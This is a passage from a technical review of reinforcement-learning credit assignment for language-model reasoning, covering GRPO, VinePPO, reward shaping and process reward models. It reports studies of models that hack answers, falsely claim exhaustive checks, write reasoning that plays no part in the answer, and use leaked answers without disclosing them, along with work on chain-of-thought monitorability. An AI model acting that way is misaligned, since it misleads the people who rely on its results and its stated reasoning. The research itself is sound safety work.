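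The main set contains 3,528 solutions by eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rate of hacked solutions was 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Among answers marked correct, the share that was hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

A panel of language models made these judgments. Experts with doctorates also labelled 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with them about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more solutions than it wrongly flagged. This is reasonable where shortcuts are as common as in the labelled set, but for a model that seldom takes them, false alarms could outnumber misses. The rise from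 textbook problems to harder ones is too large for false alarms to explain.

Some of these shortcuts are obvious, as when one model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed". Others look like proper work. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, and an automatic judge accepted the claim, but an expert found that the number is 23² × 1867. Checking each step doesn't solve the problem, because every step of a numerical search can be correct. When Ren and colleagues tried a checker that looks for wrong steps, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were hacked, and it flagged more than half of the honest ones for minor errors.

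Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers encourages this behaviour. In GRPO, if nine responses out of ten fail and one guesses correctly, every step of the lucky guess gets +0.90. The others get −0.10, including any response stating that the model could not solve the problem, so guessing is rewarded over giving up. The researchers also tested prompts that let the models abstain and forbade shortcuts. The strictest version cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%.

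However, they ran no training experiment and say they are not claiming cause and effect. Some of their results also fit the conjecture poorly. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not build as a reasoning model, took shortcuts at the highest rate. Newer versions within a model family mostly took fewer shortcuts. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, though it rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so this doesn't refute the conjecture, but it does suggest that outcome rewards are at most one cause among several.

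### Reasoning that does no work

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether outcome-only training makes a model's reasoning matter to its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model with no special training in reasoning, on 40 kinds of puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection. Before and after training, they measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning (CIR) and whether another model could get the answer from the reasoning alone (SR).

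Accuracy went up, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had mostly settled on its answer before it began to reason. Tasks on which the model's answer already depended on its reasoning, or on which the reasoning could be checked, tended to stay that way, and tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without a chain of thought. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, it was about 18 points more accurate.

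The low scores therefore seem to come mostly from tasks that the model can learn to do without writing out the steps. In a matrix-rearrangement task, for instance, the trained model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate matrices. In geometry problems, it kept writing out slopes and equations, which both the model and an outside reader could use. CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

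This result is evidence against the idea that unscored text reflects the model's computation, but it isn't evidence of concealment, since there was nothing about the matrices to hide. The danger is that a reader would mistake reasoning that played no part in producing the answer for an account of how the model got it. It is unclear how far the result extends to much larger models working on problems too hard to solve without writing anything down, where the text is more likely to contribute to the answer.

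Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they took eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained the small model to imitate these explanations, leaving out the final answers. Without this preparation, CIR ended around 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 with no examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. Outcome rewards don't reliably teach a model to produce reasoning that its answer depends on, but they evidently can sustain such reasoning once the model has learned to produce it.

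The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same, although the extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks the model could barely do. The gains in SR remained under the stricter version of the measure, so the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning. But this remedy rewards the reasoning, so it gives up the protection that the argument for leaving reasoning unscored relies on.

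Neither remedy shows that the model would disclose a shortcut, since load-bearing steps can still leave out a hint.

### Monitorability depends on the training data

Outcome-only training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Earlier studies had reported improvements early in training, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined these more systematically in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and varied the training data.

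They used the same monitorability score as Guan and colleagues, on which random guessing gets 0.25. Most of the tests measured whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that a hint had affected the answer. The figures below are averages over the two models on science, code and general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 updates | Further gain by update 800 |
|---|---|---|
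| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column records the best point in the first 300 updates, so random variation alone would make it somewhat positive, and the differences between kinds of data are more informative. Training on science questions made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder to monitor on code. The largest early gains came from instruction-following data, in which the model has to satisfy explicit requirements. Training on the other data for 600 updates and then on instruction following for another 600 produced the highest peak scores for both models, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller one.

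Performance and monitorability didn't reliably improve together. The smaller model's average monitorability score was 0.21 after training on mathematics problems it usually got wrong, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that correct answers were too rare for the model to develop consistent patterns of reasoning. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since a group of responses provides no training signal if they all fail.

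The reason monitorability sometimes improves is less clear. Checkpoints whose responses were more predictable tended to be easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. In the more monitorable checkpoints, both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, while the answer attended less to the reasoning. They warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", because a model that attends closely to the prompt may be more likely to mention a hint in it, even if the model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning.

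As a check, they altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and tested whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints that did well on this test mostly did well on the hint tests too. The agreement was less consistent for the smaller model. The gains in monitorability are therefore probably not just an artefact of the hint tests. They also don't contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that reasoning can lose its influence on the answer during training.

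### Drift away from ordinary language

A chain of thought can be load-bearing and still be of little use to a monitor if nobody else can understand it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied whether outcome-only training makes this happen. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) They define the language drift of a model π as

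$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

P^HL(· | x) is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for question x. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows without limit as the model's probability for something people write approaches 0.

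Sullivan and Koller prove that training on outcomes puts no limit on drift. They imagine a model that writes whatever chain of thought people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the original never lowers the expected reward, but it increases the drift without limit. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does limit drift, because a model that moves too far from the texts gets worse at imitating them.

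This theorem formalizes the point that an outcome reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text. It shows what training allows, but not what training is likely to do. The imagined model doesn't need its reasoning to get the answer right, whereas a real model that uses its chain of thought as working memory can't write just anything and still get the answer right. The theorem also omits the penalty that GRPO often includes for moving away from a reference model.

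Sullivan and Koller also prove that, for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They take this to suggest that monitorability can't be improved without harming performance. But their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would have infinite drift, because people sometimes make mistakes. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model whose reasoning stays entirely readable.

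Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone. They reply that if a model kept writing human-like reasoning but gave correct answers to problems people usually get wrong, the reasoning would have to mean something different from what it means when people write it. That would follow if the model kept writing the same wrong reasoning, but it could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. This would change what the model tends to write without making it harder to read.

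Their experiments are more informative about when drift happens. They expected it on tasks where the model has to learn something new rather than draw on an ability it already has. They trained three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on school word problems, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating worked solutions. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at various points and asked three other models to guess its final answer without seeing the question.

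The task was largely new to Llama and Gemma. They solved only a few percent of the problems before training, and 23% and 12% respectively after reinforcement learning. Their reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving an answer. Its reasoning was about equally legible after either kind of training.

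The drift was mild. In a question about a $100 grooming session for a dog, the Llama model wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100" and then got the right price for the grooming. The sentence is clumsy and literally false, but a reader can follow it. The experiment used only three small models and one set of problems, so it can't show how much a large model would drift if trained for much longer. Sullivan and Koller also did not test whether limiting drift lowers performance.

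A chain of thought can drift without becoming a private code. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that when researchers used GRPO to train multilingual models on problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, the chains of thought reverted to the language that had dominated the models' original training. A monitor that can process that language could still read them.

Less predictable changes would be harder to deal with. Sullivan and Koller repeated each training run five times with different random seeds and had the resulting models read one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the models trained by reinforcement learning understood one another less well than those trained by imitation. The models' reasoning had changed in different ways even when the starting model, data and reward were the same, so a monitor trained the same way as the model it watches would not necessarily understand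 it any better.

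## Monte Carlo rollouts credit a step by the change in the chance of success

GRPO estimates the model's chance of success only at the start of the response, while Monte Carlo credit estimates it at every step. The model writes several continuations, called rollouts, from just before a step and several more from just after it. The step's credit is the difference between the two success rates.

The best-known method of this kind is VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues released in 2024 and published in its final form in 2025. It modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value network, to predict V(s). VinePPO drops the value network, estimates V(s) by sampling instead, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged.

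### How VinePPO works

For each response in a training batch:

1. The training procedure splits the response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation.
2. At the start of each step, it feeds the question and the text so far back into the model, which writes K continuations.
3. It checks the final answers and averages the rewards, which gives an estimate of V(s).
4. It credits each step with the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it, and gives that number to every token in the step.

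In symbols,

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A(s_t,a_t)=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

where η_k is the k-th continuation from s_t and R(η_k) is its reward. For the last step, the response's own reward takes the place of the later estimate. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and VinePPO doesn't train the model on them.

Branching from the middle of an episode is an old idea, but few environments allow it because the program has to return to an exact earlier state. With text, the program only has to give the model the same opening text again.

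The table shows what the credits in the divisor example would be if the value estimates were perfect. The middle column is for a response that factors 36 correctly, then writes 7 × 13 = 81 and never corrects the error.

| Step | Correct response | Response ending in 81 | Correct response, answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restating the question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. "36 = 2² × 3²." | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
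| 3. "Let me double-check." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The multiplication | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Total | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |

The credits sum to the final reward minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. GRPO gives this same total to every step. With Monte Carlo rollouts, the factoring step earns +0.50 even in the response that fails.

In one of Kazemnejad and colleagues' real examples, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the model had to find g(4). It tried to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. That step got −0.6 and every later step got 0, because the model never recovered. In another example, the model was adding 2 to a fraction. It got −0.3 for rewriting 2 as 14/7 and +0.4 for then combining the two fractions, though Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that neither step was an error or an insight. Sampling noise may partly explain these values.

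### How noisy the credits are

Each value estimate is a success rate over K attempts. If the true chance is p, its standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/K. A credit is the difference between two such estimates, so for a step that moves the chance from p to q the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{K}}$$

By default, VinePPO estimates each chance of success from K = 9 rollouts. The chance is 0.90 both before and after "Let me double-check", so the remark's true credit is zero, but its estimated credit has a standard error of √(0.18/9), or about 0.14. That is more than the true credit of step 4, which is 0.10. The remark would get exactly zero about a third of the time, and otherwise it would be equally likely to get a reward or a penalty.

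The next table compares this noise with GRPO's. It gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the credit a step receives and its true advantage, assuming GRPO's baseline is exactly 0.40.

| Step | True advantage | VinePPO, K = 1 | VinePPO, K = 9 | VinePPO, K = 256 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 2 | +0.50 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
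| 4 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Monte Carlo rollouts with nine continuations beat GRPO at every step, by the widest margin at the steps that contribute little. The results are mixed with a single continuation.

The credits in any one long response would still be hard to interpret, because so few steps matter. In one small model that Du and colleagues studied, only about 2% did. In a response where the chance of success stays at 0.90, around 22% of the steps that have no effect would get a credit of at least 0.22, positive or negative. Most of the large credits would then go to steps that have no effect. This matters less for training, where the errors cancel over many responses, than for finding the important step in a particular response. To find such steps, Du and colleagues used many more continuations per step and pooled neighbouring steps with similar values, because testing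 each step separately produced many false positives.

### What VinePPO achieved

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, after training them to imitate worked solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems. Each method could use 64 responses per training question. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several other methods, and its lead was larger on MATH. At the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO was more accurate than the other methods on new problems.

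VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the value network was the likely cause of the gap in their results. To approximate the true values, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step. They then took five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave its highest value to the best one. The value network did little better than chance for most of training, and its errors grew towards the end of a response. They suspect that it had memorized common openings, which look alike, and couldn't generalize to the more varied text that follows. Developers usually check a value network by measuring the share of the variation in values that it explains. That share looked healthy at 0.7 to 0.9, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

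Sampling rollouts makes each training step slower. On MATH, an average training step with the smaller model took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO. With the larger model, it took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO. But VinePPO needed far fewer training steps to match PPO's best accuracy, so it got there 3.0 times faster with the smaller model and 1.51 times faster with the larger one. Raising K, the number of rollouts per reasoning step, from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and also made better use of computing time.

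These models are small by current standards, and their responses were limited to 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model may write a thousand steps. Sampling nine continuations from every step, each on average half as long as the response, would produce about 4,500 times as much text as the response. VinePPO's time savings are therefore weak evidence of similar savings on long chains of thought, unless the training procedure samples from only a few points.

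### Why better credit leaves the goal unchanged

Outcome-only credit and Monte Carlo credit look very different in the tables, but they push the model in the same direction on average. To see why, suppose that every step gets the credit R − b, where R is the outcome reward and b is a baseline that was fixed before the model started writing. The average contribution of step t to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s_t,a_t)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

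The two sides are equal because Q(s_t, a_t) is defined as the average of R over everything the model might write after taking step a_t in state s_t.

The baseline b can now give way to V(s_t). Take any number c(s) that depends on the state but not on which step the model chooses there. Its average contribution is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,c(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=c(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=c(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

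Both b and V(s_t) are numbers of this kind, so exchanging one for the other changes nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t))\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains the true advantage. Monte Carlo credit also averages to the true advantage if the continuations come from the current model, so its expected update is the same. This holds for any K, even 1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation to show why rewards received before an action can be left out of the action's credit.

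In the divisor example, outcome-only credit gives "Let me double-check" and every alternative to it an average of +0.50, while Monte Carlo credit gives them all 0. Neither method makes the remark more or less likely on average, because its alternatives get the same credit.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a score for the whole response gives an unbiased update even if each token earns its own unobservable reward, as long as the score equals the (discounted) sum of those hidden rewards. The paper concludes that developers can treat the training algorithm as a black box and concentrate on scoring whole responses well. The proof supports this conclusion for the average direction of the update, but it doesn't show that the noise is harmless, and VinePPO's faster training suggests that the noise slows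 learning.

If outcome rewards don't distinguish an honest derivation from a decorative one, Monte Carlo credit won't either. It might, however, affect how much the model drifts by accident. Many ways of writing earn the same reward, and noisy updates move the model among them at random. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO for a given amount of change from the starting model. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to VinePPO making no update for the many steps with zero credit. Fewer unnecessary changes could help keep reasoning readable, though the researchers didn't test that.

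### When a process reward changes the goal

Adding a separate reward for individual steps changes the training objective to the outcome reward plus the step rewards. Suppose a developer wants more checking and adds 0.05 to the reward for each "Let me double-check". A response with twenty such remarks and a wrong answer would score 1.00, as much as a correct response with none. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer responses. A bonus given only once per response doesn't accumulate, but it may still change which responses score best.

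There is one kind of step reward that is safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and reward each step with the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a response that runs from s₀ to s_T, the step rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero whenever a response ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every response to the same question, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *TACO* credits this result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. It holds for any potential, even one that measures progress poorly. In the example, the potential could rise by 0.05 with every "Let me double-check". The model would gain 0.05 each time, then lose all of it at the end, when the potential returns to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model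 Guidance* (2026) notes that, for episodes of finite length, the only condition is that the potential is zero at the end.

The guarantee applies to the total reward, so training has to credit a step with its own reward and all later rewards, including the deduction that offsets its gain. If each step were credited only with its immediate reward, the remark would keep its 0.05 and the last step would take the whole deduction. VinePPO can use the immediate difference because its potential is V(s) itself, and a change in V(s) is already the full advantage. The same shortcut isn't safe with a scorer that estimates something else.

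Papers disagree on whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a proof that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly when the potential changes along with the policy. The cancellation only requires that one version of the potential scores the whole response, so changes between updates don't affect it.

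Some methods use this form of reward without keeping the guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) credits segments of reasoning with their gain in potential, but its discount depends on the segment's length. The discount is meant to save tokens, so it deliberately changes the original goal. TACO rewards a tool call according to whether it changes a trial answer from wrong to right. GRPO then rescales the result, so TACO cites the 1999 theorem only to support the form of its reward and doesn't claim that the guarantee still holds.

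### Where practice departs from the derivation

Real training algorithms also depart from the derivation above, even without process rewards.

One reason is clipping. PPO, VinePPO and GRPO make several small updates from each batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these can go. With the settings in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, a positive credit stops affecting a token once the token is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, and a negative credit stops once it is 20% less likely. The first update is unaffected. After that, clipping removes the effect of some credits, so a credit shared by every option no longer cancels exactly. This can harm GRPO more than VinePPO, because GRPO gives large credits to idle steps, while VinePPO's credits for them are close to zero.

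GRPO also divides the credits by the spread of the group's scores. This roughly doubles the credits for a question that the model solves 40% of the time, but makes them 4.6 times as large for one it solves 5% of the time. The division changes the goal of training, because very hard and very easy questions count for more than they would in a plain average of accuracy. VinePPO instead divides by the spread over the whole batch, so all questions get the same factor and the division mainly affects the size of the update.

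Kazemnejad and colleagues also point out that GRPO's baseline is biased, because the average includes the score of the response it is compared with. This turns out to be mild. In a group of G responses, let M be the average reward of the whole group and M₋ᵢ the average when response i is left out. Then

$$R_i-M=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-M_{-i})$$

The bracket on the right is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses, which is an unbiased comparison. With ten responses, GRPO's credits are 0.9 times this difference. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, this bias makes the update smaller but doesn't change its direction.

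### Cheaper and more targeted variants

Most later methods are designed to get some of the benefit with fewer samples. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes several such methods. SPO estimates values only at the boundaries between larger segments. TEMPO arranges the responses in a tree so that branches can share their openings. SCAR uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits a segment with its average contribution over all the orders in which the segments could be added.

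In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) avoid extra sampling. They correctly note that the group average estimates the value of the question and becomes inaccurate further into the response. By the derivation above, this inaccuracy adds noise to the update but doesn't bias it. They therefore weight tokens by position, which raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by more than 3 points over GRPO. But a token's position doesn't show whether it helped, so this is finer credit only in a limited sense.

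The rollout method that takes the least computing cuts each response only once. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 90% of its length, sampled eight continuations, and replaced the reward for the whole response with the average reward of the continuations. This roughly doubles the computing needed for sampling.

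The double rollout is meant to stop rewarding lucky guesses. When correct responses to hard problems were cut off at the 90% mark and continued from there, the continuations reached the right answer only 74% of the time on average. As in the earlier example, GRPO gives +0.90 to every step of a lucky guess when the other nine responses fail. If the guess would succeed only once in ten tries from the 90% mark, the double rollout replaces its reward of 1 with about 0.1, which is no better than the group average, so the credit disappears.

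Qian and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which started at 89.6% on the 2026 AIME. It reached 95.4% with double rollouts and 91.5% with GRPO. Giving GRPO eight times as many responses per question took far more compute and raised its score only to 91.9%. Double rollouts with just two continuations reached 94.6%. Gains on other benchmarks were uneven, and on one coding benchmark double rollouts did slightly worse than GRPO. An AIME has only 30 problems, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run by its scores on the same tests they reported, so the scores are probably a little too high for all the methods.

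The method still gives every token in a response the same credit. In the divisor example, a cut after step 3 would give all four steps 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50. For the steps before the cut, this is an unbiased and less noisy version of GRPO. But the credit for step 4 no longer depends on what step 4 contains, so on average the steps after the cut get no training. Qian and colleagues partly make up for this by replacing any response that has a wrong answer but positive credit with one of its correct continuations. They don't replace responses that have a correct answer but negative credit, because they want to discourage lucky guesses.

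In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have the model locate the decisive step itself. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds its first error and proposes a single corrected step. They then train it to imitate the attempt up to the error, followed by the correction, before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. Together the two stages raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, by nearly 14%. Because the credit depends on the model's judgement of where it went wrong, this method might miss a harmful step that looks fine, which a rollout would find.

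### Whether re-feeding the text restores the model's state

All these rollouts rely on the model continuing from a piece of text as it would have the first time, which is nearly true. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens. When it gets the same text as a new prompt, it recomputes those results with the arithmetic grouped differently, and rounding errors make them slightly different.

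In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how much re-feeding the text, instead of resuming from the stored state, affects credit on school word problems. Matteson chose tokens where the model had nearly picked a different one, and credited each token with its success rate minus that of the runner-up. In the main test, re-feeding the text changed the sign of the credit (or moved it to or from zero) in 33.8% of cases, while repeating the measurement from the stored state did so in 15.1%. Across six setups, the gap between the two rates was 14 to 28 percentage points. The gap disappeared when Matteson used software that always does the arithmetic in the same order.

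Few credits changed from clearly positive to clearly negative, and the errors averaged out to about zero. Matteson used the same random seeds for every pass, so repeated runs from the stored state often reproduced the same continuations, while a tiny rounding difference was enough to change a continuation. Re-feeding therefore probably acts much like drawing a fresh sample. Methods such as VinePPO, which average over many responses, should be largely unaffected. The errors are a more serious problem for studies that pick out individual "critical tokens", since the set of tokens selected could change a great deal.

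Zhang's survey generalizes this point. An experimenter can restore the same state before a step, try both the step and an alternative, and treat the two branches alike afterwards. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the step's effect compared with that alternative. With only a log of the text and the outcomes, it may be impossible to tell even whether the step raised or lowered the reward.

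Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which can be restated in terms of a server. Suppose an agent restarts a server exactly when it has hung, which the log doesn't record, and every task succeeds. Restarting might be essential when the server hangs and harmless otherwise, in which case it helps on average. Or a hung server might recover by itself and restarting a healthy one might break it, in which case restarting hurts on average. The logs are identical in both cases. VinePPO largely avoids this problem because it reruns the model, and for a model that only writes text, the text contains everything that matters apart from rounding. The problem becomes serious for agents that change files or websites, because supplying the same text again doesn't undo those changes.

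### Does this credit make steps load-bearing?

The worked examples give little evidence that Monte Carlo credit trains models to produce steps their answers depend on, even though a step gets this credit only if it changes the chance of success.

An idle remark like "Let me double-check" earns zero credit on average, which is better than rewarding or penalizing it along with the rest of the response. But zero credit isn't a penalty, so the model has no reason to stop writing the remark. On hard problems, the credit does separate real checks from idle ones. Du and colleagues found that when a small model solved a problem, the steps in which it dealt with its own uncertainty were among the most likely to matter. Monte Carlo credit would reward those steps and give nothing to remarks that only sound like them.

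It also rewards any other step that raises the chance of success. The false factorization 36 = 2² × 3³, which raised that chance from 0.40 to 0.70, would earn +0.30. A private shorthand that only the model can understand would earn as much as a clear sentence. Openly copying the leaked answer still earns +0.54 while the model is learning to use it. If the model uses the note silently, the credits for the steps of its derivation add up to the same +0.54, so it gains nothing by disclosing its source.

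Once the model relies on the note every time, every step gets zero credit, just as it would for a strong model that always solves the problem honestly. The credit then gives the model no reason to make the derivation more honest or to keep it at all. This will probably happen more often with stronger models. Du and colleagues found that a small model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step onwards in 24% of responses, and in 61% with its thinking mode switched on. When the chance of success is already high at the first step, later steps can't raise it as much.

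*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes deleting a random step during training, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalizing it if the answer stays the same. This changes the training goal and could punish good reasoning. If the factoring of 36 is deleted, a capable model will factor it again and still answer 91. A genuine check that confirms earlier work would also count as decorative, because deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. The method scored better than correctness-only training on the reward it trains for, which is weak evidence that the reasoning became more faithful.

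No published study seems to have trained the same model with Monte Carlo credit and with outcome-only credit and compared how faithful or monitorable the reasoning became. Du and colleagues used Monte Carlo credit only to analyse finished models. The closest training study is *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), in which a detector looks for unfaithful sentences and the model writes a new continuation from just before the faulty one. The study also uses a process reward model, so its results can't isolate the effect of the rollouts. The direct comparison would be fairly easy to run on models as small as Kazemnejad and colleagues'. The derivation suggests that any difference would be modest and would come from lower noise and the side effects of clipping.

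## Learned process rewards and what they are trained to predict

Monte Carlo credit requires sampling fresh continuations for every step of every response. A process reward model (PRM) avoids most of this sampling by learning to predict a step's score from its text. Developers label a large set of steps once, train a model on the labels, and use it to score new steps the policy writes. What the scores mean depends on where the labels come from, so two PRMs with the same design can measure different things.

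### How a step scorer learns

Most PRMs start as ordinary language models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the part of the model that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs one number at the end of each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, kept that part and trained the model to predict a label after each step. Their PRM can score a whole solution in one pass.

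The usual training method minimizes the cross-entropy loss. If y_i is the label of step i (1 for good, 0 for bad) and r_i is the model's score for it, the loss over a solution with K steps is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]$$

Suppose the model can't distinguish between the steps in a group, so it gives them all the same score r, and a share q of them have the label 1. Their average loss is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is smallest when r = q. A well-trained score is therefore the probability that the labelling method would label the step as good.

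Most labels measure either correctness or the chance of success. The table gives both for the divisor example, with the advantage for comparison. The last two rows show the false factorization, which the model often corrects, and the true factorization when the prompt contains the answer.

| Step | Correctness | Chance of success after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restating the question | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
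| 2. "36 = 2² × 3²." | 1 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| 3. "Let me double-check." | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4. "The sum is 7 × 13 = 91." | 1 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| "36 = 2² × 3³" instead of step 2 | 0 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Step 2 with the answer leaked | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Scoring steps by correctness gives the idle remark in step 3 the same score as the factoring, while scoring them by the chance of success puts the false factorization above an accurate restatement of the question. With the leak, the factoring gets the maximum score under both methods, even though the model took its answer from the note.

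A process reward model (PRM) that predicts the chance of success estimates the value function V(s), so a developer who wants the advantage of a step has to subtract the score before the step from the score after it.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems, written by a model based on GPT-4. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no worked solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress. They marked all other steps negative, and for most of the project they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

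These instructions separate correctness from progress, but the researchers then counted neutral steps as good, which worked slightly better. Their scores therefore estimate correctness, and "Let me double-check" would score as well as factoring 36. The drawback of accepting neutral steps appeared in an early phase of the project, when labellers rated several possible next steps and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made almost no progress.

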